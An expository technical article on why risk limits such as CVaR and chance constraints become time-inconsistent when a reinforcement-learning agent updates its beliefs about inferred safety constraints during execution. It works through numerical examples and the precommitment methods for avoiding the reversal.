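# Time inconsistency of risk limits when beliefs about constraints change during execution

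## Inferred constraints, beliefs and limits on risk

A risk limit caps the danger a plan may carry, for example by requiring that the chance of entering a forbidden area stay below 5%. Time inconsistency arises when a planner picks the best plan the limit allows, starts carrying it out, then solves the problem again partway through and gets a different answer. The original plan may no longer be the best one, or it may now break the limit. Agents that must infer the safety rules are especially prone to this because their beliefs about the rules can change while they are acting.

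### Reward and constraint cost

The usual model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an episode is one run from start to finish. In the basic version, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

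*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes constrained reinforcement learning, in which each step produces a reward and a constraint cost that measures how badly the action breaks some rule. The agent maximises reward while keeping the expected total cost under a threshold. Because safety is measured separately from reward, nobody has to decide how many minutes saved are worth one collision.

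A limit on expected cost is fairly weak. A plan that always costs 1 has the same expected cost as a plan that costs 100 in one run out of a hundred and nothing otherwise, but most people who care about safety would not treat them alike. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, make this point about overloads and failures in energy systems, and instead limit the probability that the total cost exceeds a budget.

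### Inferring the constraint

All of this assumes that someone has written down the cost function, which often nobody can do. Liu and colleagues give the example of merging on a highway. The acceptable gap between cars depends on speed, traffic and weather, and experienced drivers follow a rule they could not state. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to recover such rules from expert behavior by inferring which prohibitions would explain the experts' detours.

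Demonstrations rarely settle the matter. Different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour, and experts never visit most of the places an agent might go. So it makes sense to keep a probability distribution over the possible constraints, the constraint posterior, and to update it by Bayes' rule. Write θ for a candidate constraint and D for the evidence:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) · p(θ) / p(D)

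Here p(θ) is the prior, the probability of θ before the evidence, and p(D | θ) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing that evidence if θ were true. Dividing by p(D) scales the results so they sum to one. The environment's transition probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel, as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes for the related problem of inferring rewards.

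Suppose the prior probability that a corridor is off limits is 0.1. An expert who is allowed to use the corridor still walks around it 30% of the time, and an expert who is not allowed to use it always walks around it. Seeing one expert walk around it raises the probability to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3), or about 0.27. Seeing three in a row do so raises it to about 0.80. Seeing a single expert walk through the corridor would reduce it to zero.

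*Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) infers a posterior distribution over possible constraints, where earlier methods produced a single best guess. Its algorithm, BICRL, proposes a set of forbidden states, computes how probable the demonstrations would be for a nearly optimal expert who avoided those states, and repeats this many times to build up the posterior. It works mainly in worlds with a finite list of states. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) also infers the severity of each constraint, using demonstrations that a person has sorted into better and worse groups.

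In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) present a more recent method that handles continuous spaces. It represents the unknown constraint by a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The algorithm finds the informative points in a demonstration, where the expert's path touches the hidden boundary, and fits the distribution to them. It then draws several plausible constraints from the distribution and requests new demonstrations that should pass where the remaining uncertainty is greatest. In tests that included a simulated quadcopter and a real seven-joint robot arm, the method recovered the constraints more accurately than requesting demonstrations at random.

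### Evidence that arrives during the episode

Demonstrations mostly come before the agent sets off, but other evidence can arrive during execution. Santos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, built a robot that extends its map of no-go zones while driving, when a person tells it to keep off a rug or away from a taped-off area. The robot finds the object in its camera image, marks the patch of floor as forbidden and recomputes its safety controller. The map holds a set with no probabilities attached, so it can't record that an instruction was vague, as a posterior could. In a simulated home gym, an instruction that named the floor mat and weights produced a zone 0.83 times the true size, while the vaguer "exercise station" produced one 4.04 times the true size.

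People also intervene physically. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) treats a push on a robot's arm as evidence about what the person wants, and finds that the timing of the push helps the robot guess the goal early but adds little about fine-grained constraints. An emergency stop carries even less information because it is a yes-or-no signal. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports that methods which learn only to avoid being stopped do well when the signal is informative and get worse as it weakens. Other agents' movements are also evidence, and *Inverse Safety Filtering* (2026) uses them to infer those agents' constraints online. Finally, the agent may observe a cost, such as an unexpected contact force, after doing something it should not have done.

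Of these sources, a road sign is visible to anyone who passes, whereas a stop or an observed cost comes only after the agent has taken some risk.

### The posterior as part of the state

A state in an MDP must contain everything about the past that matters for the future. When the constraint is unknown, position alone is not enough, because two agents in the same position may have good reason to act differently if only one of them has passed a warning sign.

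Adding the posterior repairs this. Given the current state s, the current posterior b and an action a, the planner can compute the probability of each next observation by averaging over the candidate constraints, weighted by b. Once the observation arrives, Bayes' rule fixes the next posterior b′ exactly. Nothing else from the history is needed, so the pair (s, b) behaves as the state of a larger MDP, the Bayes-adaptive MDP. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) calls the pair a sufficient statistic for the observed history. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the equation for the best achievable value, with R for the reward, γ for the discount on later rewards and s′ for the next state:

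V(s, b) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, b, a) · V(s′, b′) }

Solving this exactly is infeasible for most problems, so practical systems approximate the solution. *UAMDP* (2025), for instance, repeatedly samples from the belief, plans a few steps ahead under a risk criterion, acts, and updates the belief.

A planner of this kind already models future evidence, including how probable a sign is and what it would believe after seeing one. The problem with risk limits therefore does not come from failing to anticipate that evidence.

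The equation above is for expected totals. A limit on the distribution of the total cost requires adding the cost so far to the state, because an agent that has used most of its budget faces a different problem from one that has used none. Lu and Yi do this by tracking the remaining budget alongside the state. If the agent never learns whether an earlier step was a violation, the cost so far is uncertain, and the belief has to cover that too.

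### Chance constraints, VaR and CVaR

Let C be the total cost of an episode. A chance constraint requires that the probability of violation be at most δ. If a violation occurs when C exceeds a budget d, the constraint is P(C > d) ≤ δ.

Value at risk, or VaR, at level α is the smallest number that C exceeds with probability at most α. Conditional value at risk, CVaR, at level α is the average cost over the worst α share of outcomes. The standard formula, due to Rockafellar and Uryasev, is

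CVaR = min over u of { u + E[(C − u)⁺] / α }

where (C − u)⁺ is the amount by which C exceeds u, or zero if it does not. The u that achieves the minimum is the VaR.

If a plan costs 0 with probability 0.90, 5 with probability 0.07 and 20 with probability 0.03, its mean cost is 0.95. With α = 0.05, the VaR is 5, because the cost exceeds 0 with probability 0.10, which is more than α, and exceeds 5 with probability 0.03, which is less. The worst 5% of outcomes consist of the 3% that cost 20 and 2% that cost 5, so the CVaR is (0.03 × 20 + 0.02 × 5)/0.05 = 14. The formula gives the same result, since its values at u = 0, 5 and 20 are 19, 14 and 20, and the smallest is 14.

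If the worst cost rises from 20 to 2,000, the VaR stays at 5 while the CVaR rises to 1,202. A chance constraint also ignores how bad a violation is. If the CVaR at level α is at most d, then C exceeds d with probability at most α. *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) proves this for a robot's safety margin. The converse is false, since the plan above, with its original worst cost of 20, comfortably meets a 5% chance constraint with a budget of 5 but has a CVaR nearly three times that budget.

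Enwerem and colleagues tested such a CVaR limit on a simulated robot hand that pushes an object into a partly filled slot whose position is known only roughly. The hand succeeded in 82% of trials with no contact violations, compared with 50% for a baseline with a chance constraint. The baseline also differed in using a single best guess of the slot's position, so the difference in success rates can't be attributed to CVaR alone.

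Conventions vary between papers. Enwerem and colleagues label the same quantity by 1 − α, so their 0.95 corresponds to α = 0.05 here. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) uses payoffs instead of costs, so the worst outcomes are the lowest values.

### Static and conditional risk

A static risk measure evaluates an episode's total cost once, at the start. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) trains one of its financial agents this way, applying CVaR to the sum of all costs, and describes the resulting strategy as a precommitment. Conditional risk is risk evaluated again later, given what the agent has observed by then. CVaR is ordinarily a static measure despite the "conditional" in its name, and Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) warn readers about this confusion in *Dynamic Programming for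 Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*.

The two evaluations can differ greatly for the same plan. Suppose a light comes on halfway through the episode in exactly the 10% of cases where the plan above ends with a cost of 5 or 20.

| Measure | At the start | Light on (probability 0.1) | Light off (probability 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 0.95 | 9.5 | 0 |
| P(C > 5) | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0 |
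| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 14 | 20 | 0 |

The weighted average of the conditional means equals the initial mean, since 0.1 × 9.5 is 0.95. The probabilities average in the same way, although a limit of 0.05 that is met at the start is far exceeded once the light is on. The CVaRs do not, because the weighted average of 20 with the light on and 0 with it off is 2, while the static CVaR is 14.

To evaluate risk at every stage, a planner needs a family of conditional risk measures, one per stage, which *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) calls a dynamic risk measure. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) stresses that these measures determine whether a policy still counts as optimal later, so a policy that is time consistent under one family can be inconsistent under another.

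### Uncertainty about the constraint and chance in the world

Some of the risk in C comes from not knowing the rule, and some comes from randomness in the world, such as a wheel that slips. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, call these epistemic and aleatory risk. Their epistemic CVaR averages out the world's randomness within each candidate model and is then computed over the worst share of models. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead takes the CVaR of the total return, which covers both kinds of risk.

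An unknown constraint is drawn once and then stays fixed. Suppose an agent enters a zone ten times, and the probability that the zone is forbidden is 0.02. If the zone's status is fixed, the agent commits no violations with probability 0.98 and ten violations with probability 0.02. If some process redrew the status independently before each entry, the probability of at least one violation would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.18. The expected number of violations is 0.2 in both cases, but evidence about the zone's status at one entry is informative about later entries only when the status is fixed.

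### A zone and a warning sign

The smallest useful example has one zone, one possible sign and one decision. The zone is forbidden with probability 0.02. Entering it costs 10 if it is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. A detour always costs 4 and is never a violation. Before choosing, the agent passes the place where a warning sign may stand. The sign is always there if the zone is forbidden, and it is there with probability 4/49, about 0.082, if the zone is allowed. (Perhaps somebody forgot to take it down.)

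The example measures the harm of a violation and the loss from the detour on one scale. This relaxes the separation between reward and constraint cost, but it lets CVaR apply to a single total, C. The detour adds 4 to C but nothing to the violation probability, which is all that a chance constraint limits.

| | Sign | No sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Allowed | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
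| Total | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Bayes' rule gives each posterior by dividing the joint probability that the zone is forbidden by the column total. The probability that the zone is forbidden is 0.02/0.10 = 0.2 with the sign and 0/0.90 = 0 without it. Weighted by the probability of each observation, the posteriors average to the prior, 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.02, as they must if the likelihoods are right. If the figure for stray signs is wrong, the 0.2 will be wrong too.

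An agent that kept only the most probable constraint would treat the zone as allowed both before and after seeing the sign, since the probability that the zone is forbidden rises only to 0.2. That is still a tenfold increase, and an agent that keeps the full posterior takes it into account, which is enough to reverse its plan under some risk criteria. At the start, this agent can commit to entering the zone regardless of the sign, commit to taking the detour regardless, or plan to choose between them based on the sign.

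## How a belief update overturns a plan

Suppose the agent chooses a plan to minimize the CVaR of the total cost C at level α = 0.1. If it enters the zone whether or not it sees the sign, C is 10 with probability 0.02 and 0 otherwise. The worst 10% of outcomes are the 2% where C is 10 and another 8% where C is 0, so the CVaR is 0.02 × 10/0.1 = 2. If it detours on seeing the sign and enters otherwise, C is 4 with probability 0.1, and the CVaR is 4. Always detouring also gives a CVaR of 4. The best plan is therefore to enter regardless of the sign.

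Then the sign appears, and the probability that the zone is forbidden rises to 0.2. The worst 10% of the remaining outcomes all cost 10, so entering now has a CVaR of 10. The detour still costs 4, so an agent that solves the problem again takes it.

| | CVaR at the start | CVaR after the sign | Mean at the start | Mean after the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter despite the sign | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 2 |
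| Detour after the sign | 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 4 |

An agent that will always switch on seeing the sign is following the second plan from the outset, and by the original criterion that plan is twice as risky as the first. If a designer had required a CVaR of at most 3 at the start, the approved plan would have met the limit, but the agent's actual behaviour would have exceeded it. The same reversal happens for every α between 0.05 and 0.5, not just for α = 0.1. Below that range the agent plans to detour from the start, and above it the agent enters both before and after the update.

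A chance constraint also leads to a reversal. Suppose the agent travels as efficiently as it can while keeping the probability of a violation at or below 0.05. Entering regardless of the sign has a violation probability of 0.02, so the agent may plan to do it. After the agent sees the sign, the probability rises to 0.2, four times the limit, and the agent has to detour. By the original standard, this switch cuts the violation probability from 0.02 to zero, but it adds a detour that the original limit did not require.

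### Where the reversal comes from

The CVaR agent's plan changed because the set of outcomes that counts as the worst 10% changed, even though the agent updated its beliefs correctly by Bayes' rule and had allowed for the sign from the start. At the start, this set is the worst 10% of everything that might happen. After the sign, it is the worst 10% of the cases with a sign, or 1% of the original total, and the zone is forbidden in all of those cases. Keeping the same α therefore leaves the agent considering a tail one tenth the size, which makes it far more cautious.

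The minimisation formula for CVaR shows the same thing. The minimising threshold u for entering is 0 at the start and 10 after the sign. This threshold depends on the probabilities, which makes CVaR nonlinear in them.

Violation probabilities average across branches, unlike CVaRs, so the chance constraint fails for a different reason. Its limit applies only to the average, so a safe branch can compensate for a dangerous one. If a branch has probability p and the rest of the plan is perfectly safe, the violation probability within that branch can be as high as δ/p, which here is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. If the sign appeared with probability below 0.05, a plan could meet the limit even if it were certain to violate the constraint after the sign appeared. A chance constraint set at the start is therefore loosest after the rarest observations, which are often the ones that should worry an agent most.

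### Why an unconstrained expectation does not reverse

An expected total cost splits into its branches with fixed weights:

E[C] = 0.1 · E[C | sign] + 0.9 · E[C | no sign]

Suppose that after seeing the sign, the agent found an action whose expected cost was 1 lower than that of the planned action. Including that action in the original plan would have lowered the plan's expected total cost by 0.1, so the original plan cannot have been optimal. The argument works for any number of stages and any kind of evidence. In the example, entering after the sign has an expected cost of 2 and the detour has a cost of 4, so an agent that minimises expected cost chooses to enter both before and after the update.

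The same argument fails for CVaR. With the sign, the plan to enter anyway has a conditional CVaR of 10, while the plan to detour has 4. Without the sign, both plans have 0. The plan to enter is better overall, even though it is worse in one branch and equal in the other.

The argument for expectations also assumes that the agent can change its action in one branch without affecting what it may do in another. A shared limit breaks that assumption, because taking more risk if a sign appears leaves less risk available if it doesn't. The agent can therefore reverse its plan in a constrained problem even when everything in the problem is an expectation.

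### Consistent measures, policies and problems

Writers apply "time consistent" to risk measures, to policies and to constrained problems, and the property can hold for one and fail for another.

Time consistency of a risk measure is defined without reference to decisions. Let R_t(X) be the risk of a cost X as judged at time t. The risk measure is time consistent if R_t(X) = R_t(R_{t+1}(X)), meaning that replacing the future cost with tomorrow's assessment of its risk leaves today's assessment unchanged. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) proves that this is equivalent to an ordering condition: if X is no riskier than Y in every situation that may arise tomorrow, it is no riskier today. CVaR violates both conditions. For entering despite the sign, tomorrow's assessment is 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The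 CVaR of that assessment is 10, whereas the direct calculation gave 2.

CVaR also fails a weaker test, under which costs with equal risk in every situation tomorrow must have equal risk today. *Equivalence Between Time Consistency and Nested Formula* (Gérard, De Lara and Chancelier, 2019) gives an example with four equally likely outcomes, the first two in one situation and the last two in another. With α = 0.5, the costs (3, 3, 2, 1) and (1, 3, 2, 2) both have conditional CVaRs of 3 and 2, but at the start the first has a CVaR of 3 and the second 2.5. So no formula can recover today's CVaR from tomorrow's. Gérard and colleagues prove that such a formula exists exactly when the weaker test is passed, with almost no assumptions about what is being assessed.

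A policy is time consistent if the plan chosen at the start is still optimal when the agent solves the remaining problem later. In *Risk averse stochastic programming*, Pichler, Liu and Shapiro (2018) define this relative to a "preference system", a stated list of the criteria the agent will use at each later stage. They show that if the preference system satisfies the ordering condition and the optimal plan is unique, that plan is time consistent. The converse is false, because an agent with only one available action has a time-consistent policy under any criterion.

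A constrained problem also needs a limit for each later stage. A plan that is optimal at the start may later break that stage's limit, or a better plan may become permissible. Chow and Pavone's *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) notes, citing Osogami and Morimura, that this can happen even when the objective and the constraint both use time-consistent risk measures.

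### Haviv's example, and squander or save

Moshe Haviv published the standard example of this in 1996, and *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) reproduces it. A process starts in state x and must spend no more than 12.5% of its time, on average, in certain bad states. With probability 0.5 it moves to a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever the agent does. Otherwise it reaches state y, where the agent can choose action a, which earns $10 a step with few bad visits, or action b, which earns $20 a step with bad visits 10% of the time.

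From x, action b gives an average of 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.15, which exceeds the limit, so the optimal plan is a. From y, action b gives 0.10, which meets the limit, so the agent switches to b. All the quantities are expectations, and the agent learns nothing about any constraint. Haviv regarded b as the sensible choice at y and blamed the form of the constraint, because the plan gives up $10 a step to account for a region the agent can no longer enter once it is at y.

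In that case the original plan looks too strict in hindsight. Chong and colleagues devised a companion example, "squander or save", in which the plan looks too lax. (Chow and Pavone attribute the example to Haviv.) A person buys a lottery ticket, then decides whether to squander or save, and wants the probability of bankruptcy to be at most 0.3. Chow and Pavone use a 0.1 chance of winning and the following outcomes.

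| | Satisfaction | Probability of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Win, squander | 50 | 1 |
| Win, save | 30 | 0.05 |
| Lose, squander | 20 | 0.4 |
| Lose, save | 10 | 0.2 |

There are four plans. Saving in both cases has a bankruptcy probability of 0.185 and an expected satisfaction of 12. Squandering only after a win gives 0.28 and 14. The other two plans squander after a loss, and at 0.365 and 0.46 they break the limit. The best permitted plan is therefore to save after losing and to squander after winning, although that makes bankruptcy certain. If the person wins and then applies the limit of 0.3 again, saving is the only option left. (Chow and Pavone describe this reversal correctly, but when they later solve the problem with their own method they report a best value of 12, which overlooks the plan worth 14.)

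The plan permits squandering after a win because winning is improbable, not because a winner can afford it. Certain ruin in that branch adds only 0.1 to the total. Similarly, an agent with a 5% chance constraint may plan to enter the zone after seeing a warning sign because signs are rare, even though entering is quite dangerous when there is one.

### Limits on variance and on CVaR

Chow and Pavone give two more examples of failure, using static limits of kinds that engineers and financial planners use. One limits the variance of the total cost. A first stage costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. If it costs 10, the second stage costs another 10. If it costs 0, the agent can choose a second stage that costs 10 or one that costs 20. Choosing 10 gives totals of 10 and 20, with a mean of 15 and a variance of 25. Choosing 20 gives a total of 20 in both cases, with zero variance. If the limit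 on variance is below 25, the agent must plan to choose 20 whenever the first stage costs 0. Once the first stage is over, either choice has zero variance, so an agent that replans chooses 10.

The original plan is hard to defend here because the lower-cost choice never ends up with a higher cost, whatever happens in the first stage. This is an objection to variance as a measure of risk, and it would hold even without replanning. CVaR never ranks one plan as riskier than another if its cost is no higher in every outcome. In the zone example, entering is better if the zone is allowed and the detour is better if it is not, so neither the original plan nor the switch is clearly a mistake.

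The other failure concerns a limit on CVaR, which Chow and Pavone call average value at risk. They treat positive costs as unacceptable and require CVaR to be at most zero, at a level that corresponds to α = 2/3 here, so CVaR is the average of the worst two thirds of costs. The following numbers have the structure of their example. The agent will reach one of two equally likely states. In one, the cost is equally likely to be 10, −10 or −10, and in the other, 20, −20 or −20. CVaR is zero in each state, so the plan meets the limit wherever the agent ends up. At the start, however, there are six equally likely costs, and the worst four are 20, 10, −10 and −10. Their average is 2.5, which exceeds the limit.

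So the agent must reject a plan at the start even though it is certain to find that plan acceptable one step later. This reverses the zone example, where the initial assessment was more lenient than the later one. A CVaR limit imposed at the start can therefore be either weaker or stronger than one applied later.

### Which risk measures avoid the problem

Replacing CVaR by some other familiar measure will rarely help. Two standard requirements narrow the field. A risk measure is law invariant if it depends only on the probability distribution of the total cost. It is coherent if it meets four conditions:

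- a cost that is at least as high in every outcome is at least as risky;
- adding a certain amount to the cost adds that amount to the risk;
- multiplying every cost by a positive number multiplies the risk by the same number;
- blending two costs is never riskier than the same blend of their separate risks.

CVaR is a law-invariant coherent risk measure, but only two measures in that class, the expectation and the maximum, can be broken down into conditional versions of themselves. Pichler and colleagues report this result from a 2009 theorem by Kupper and Schachermayer.

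Beiglböck and colleagues prove a sharper form. Suppose that a time-consistent risk measure depends at the start only on the distribution of the final cost, gives a positive value to any possible loss, and applies to a setting with fresh randomness at every stage. Then it must be entropic:

R(X) = (1/γ) · log E[exp(γX)]

The parameter γ sets the aversion to risk. The formula becomes the expectation as γ approaches zero and the maximum as γ grows without limit. Only these two limits are coherent. The original theorem assumed an infinite horizon, but the new proof needs only two periods, so a designer cannot avoid the result by keeping episodes short.

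The zone example shows how an entropic agent stays consistent. With γ = 0.1, entering after the sign scores 2.95 and the detour 4. At the start, the corresponding plans score 0.34 and 0.48, so the agent prefers to enter at both times. With γ = 0.2, the scores are 4.12 and 4 after the sign and 0.60 and 0.58 at the start, so the agent prefers the detour at both times. The drawback is that the choice depends on the units of cost. If every cost doubles, the agent with γ = 0.1 takes the detour, as the agent with γ = 0.2 did before. Choices based on the maximum cost don't depend on units, but they ignore probability, so a one-in-a-million chance that the zone is forbidden counts as much as certainty.

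Beiglböck and colleagues point out that law invariance assigns the same risk to two losses with the same distribution, even if the agent learns the outcome of one early and of the other only at the end. The timing of information may well matter to an agent whose beliefs change during execution. The theorem does not apply to nested risk measures, which are time consistent but not law invariant.

### Ties, and outcomes that a measure ignores

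Even with a consistent risk measure, an optimal plan may be inconsistent. In the zone example, an agent that minimises the maximum cost could detour only after the sign appears, or detour in every case. Both plans have a maximum cost of 4, so both are optimal at the start. If no sign appears, however, the second plan still incurs a cost of 4 for an unnecessary detour.

*Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* (Shapiro and Ugurlu, 2018) gives an example of a plan that is optimal at the start but not at a later node. An agent who wants to minimize the maximum cost reaches node A or node B with equal probability, then picks a number x between 1 and 2. The cost is x at node A and 4x at node B. Choosing 1 at both nodes gives a maximum cost of 4. Choosing 2 at A and 1 at B also gives 4, so it is equally optimal at the start, but at A it incurs a cost of 2 when 1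 was available. The same happens with a nested CVaR at any α below one half.

The missing property is strict monotonicity, which requires the measured risk to fall whenever the cost falls in some outcome with positive probability and rises in none. The expectation has this property, but the maximum and CVaR do not, because they ignore improvements outside the worst outcomes. Pichler and colleagues prove that under a strict version of the ordering condition every optimal plan is time consistent. If the measure decomposes, a planner can still find a consistent plan without strictness by choosing the best action in each later situation and then working back to the start. Ties are therefore a nuisance for software that searches over whole plans at once, but they matter much less than the reversal in the CVaR example, where the plan was uniquely optimal.

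### Choosing conditional measures to suit the plan

Policy consistency depends on how the agent will judge risk later. In *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, Shapiro and Li prove that there is nearly always some choice of later risk measures under which the original plan remains optimal. Their only substantial condition on the plan is that no alternative be uniformly better, meaning that at every stage, and for every alternative, there is an event with positive probability in which the plan's immediate cost is no higher.

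The construction first subtracts the plan's own cost from the cost under assessment, so the plan always scores zero. It then compares the plan with each alternative only on the event in which the plan does no worse, and takes the highest resulting risk. No alternative can score below zero, so the plan is optimal at every stage.

To defend entering the zone after the sign, the recipe uses the event that the zone is allowed, where entering costs 0 and the detour costs 4. These are also their scores, so entering is optimal. To defend the detour, the recipe uses the event that the zone is forbidden, where entering costs 6 more than the detour. The detour then scores 0 and entering scores 6, so the detour is optimal. Each plan is therefore time consistent under the measure built for it. The defence of entering would succeed even if the sign had raised the probability of a forbidden zone to 0.999,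 because it needs only some chance that the zone is allowed.

Shapiro and Li note that the constructed measures depend on the plan and are not law invariant. Their result justifies asking anyone who calls a policy inconsistent to specify the conditional measures, but it gives no reason to carry out the original plan, because it would support almost any other plan equally well. Consistency counts in a plan's favour only if the later measures have a rationale that does not start from the plan.

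### When the model itself is unknown

So far the agent has updated a belief about one zone. Benyamine and colleagues study the general case of an MDP with unknown transition probabilities. They measure only epistemic risk by applying a risk measure to a policy's expected return across the candidate models. An unknown constraint fits this form if violating it is modeled as a transition to a bad state, with a probability the agent does not know.

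They ask which risk measures admit dynamic programming, the method of computing the value of each state from the values of its possible successors. Dynamic programming guarantees an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, and gives standard algorithms for finding one. They prove that if the unknown model stays fixed, the only monotone law-invariant measures that work in general are the worst case and the best case. If the process redraws the model independently at every step, the expectation works too. Value at risk, CVaR and the entropic measure fail in both settings. Using a different risk measure in the step-by-step equation than in the objective does not help either.

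That the expectation fails in the fixed case seems to contradict the earlier argument that expectations never reverse. A small example from the paper explains it. A process earns 1 at each step and continues with an unknown probability X, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of one half, the expected total is 2 log 2, about 1.386. The dynamic programming equation uses the average continuation probability, also one half, and gives 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.386, about 1.347.

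The gap comes from learning. A process that has continued once probably has a high X, so its expected future is better than it was at the start. By Bayes' rule, that future value is about 1.545, which gives the correct total of 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.545 = 1.386. The equation failed because it assigned one value to the state regardless of what the agent had learned. It holds for the expectation again once the state includes the belief, as in a Bayes-adaptive MDP.

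That repair fails for CVaR in the zone example, where the agent tracked its belief correctly throughout and still reversed its plan. Benyamine and colleagues leave open whether a larger state would make dynamic programming possible for CVaR in their setting. Such a state would have to include more than the belief, such as the accumulated cost or the unused part of the original risk limit.

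## The case for keeping the original CVaR objective

An agent can avoid the reversal by carrying out the plan it chose at the start, even if it would choose differently after recalculating. This is called precommitment, or resolute choice in philosophy. The main argument for it is that the designer asked for a low CVaR over whole episodes, and the original plan is the one that achieves this.

In 1,000 runs of the zone example, the average cost of the 100 worst runs is 2 if the agent always enters and 4 if it takes the detour whenever it sees the sign. A designer who cares about the worst tenth of runs should therefore want the agent to enter despite the sign.

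This comparison still holds when the sign appears, because the original plan already allowed for it. The reversal comes only from measuring the worst tenth of a smaller set of runs. The argument covers only evidence the agent's model included. A kind of sign the agent had never considered would be new knowledge, and the original plan would contain no instruction for it.

Pflug and Pichler (2015) likewise argue, in *Time Consistent Decisions and Temporal Decomposition of Coherent Risk Functionals*, that partial information must change how an agent ranks its remaining options for the agent to stay faithful to its original objective. A committed agent therefore needs a method for working out how its later preferences should differ, and there are two main ones.

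### Fixing the threshold

Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk criteria*, reduce the problem to an ordinary MDP with a larger state. They start from the minimisation formula for CVaR. The agent has to minimise over plans as well as over the threshold u, and the order of the two minimisations makes no difference:

lowest CVaR = min over u of { u + (1/α) · min over plans of E[(C − u)⁺] }

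Once u is fixed, the inner problem is to minimise the expected amount by which the total cost exceeds u. Because this is an expectation, the earlier argument that expectations do not reverse applies. The agent only has to track z, the amount of the threshold that remains, where z starts at u and each cost c reduces it to z − c. At the end, the excess is −z if z is negative and zero otherwise.

Bäuerle and Ott prove that a policy based only on the current state s and the running total z can do as well as any policy that uses the full history. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) calls such a running total a "stock" and explains that the agent can use it to tell how its present actions will affect the distribution of outcomes as seen from the start. When the constraint is unknown, the state must also include the posterior b, so it becomes (s, b, z).

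The agent finds the plan by solving the inner problem for each possible u and picking the best one. It keeps that u for the whole episode. In the zone example, with α = 0.1, three values of u are enough to show the pattern.

| u | Best plan for this u | E[(C − u)⁺] | u + E[(C − u)⁺]/0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Enter despite the sign | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 2 | Enter despite the sign | 0.16 | 3.6 |
| 4 | Detour after the sign | 0 | 4.0 |

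The best threshold is u = 0, with a CVaR of 2. When the sign appears, the agent has incurred no cost, so z is still 0. Entering has an expected excess of 0.2 × 10 = 2, compared with 4 for the detour, so the agent enters as planned. It would reverse its plan only if it chose the threshold again, because the best threshold after the sign is 4, and the detour's cost of 4 does not exceed it.

Once z has fallen to zero or below, every further unit of cost counts in full, so the agent minimises expected cost from then on. An agent that reaches the sign with z = 4 takes the detour, but one whose earlier costs have already used up that 4 enters the zone. The second agent has a reason to enter, even though it looks like a gambler chasing losses, because its run is already among the costly ones and CVaR depends only on the average cost of those runs.

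Bäuerle and Ott's version is awkward for learning algorithms because it applies no penalty until the end of the episode, which makes it hard to tell which step caused the excess. In problems with no fixed end, the only bounded solution to its equation is zero everywhere, which is useless. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) fixes both problems by penalizing each step for the excess it adds. If the threshold u is 5 and an agent incurs costs of 3 and then 4, the first step adds no excess and the second adds 2. The penalties sum to the same total as the single final penalty, so the best plan does not change.

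*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) also applies the threshold method to rewards learned from human feedback, some of which may be wrong.

### Changing the risk level

The second method keeps the costs unchanged and adjusts α as evidence arrives. It uses the fact that CVaR equals the highest expected cost an adversary could produce by reweighting the outcomes. The adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still sum to one. With α = 0.1, it can make the bad outcomes up to ten times as probable.

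Pflug and Pichler show how to divide this reweighting between stages. Suppose the agent will receive one of several possible pieces of news, where news i has probability pᵢ and the adversary gives it weight ξᵢ. Then

CVaR_α(C) = max over ξ of Σ pᵢ · ξᵢ · CVaR_{αξᵢ}(C | news i)

where each ξᵢ lies between 0 and 1/α and the weights average to one, so Σ pᵢξᵢ = 1. After news i, the risk level is no longer α but αξᵢ.

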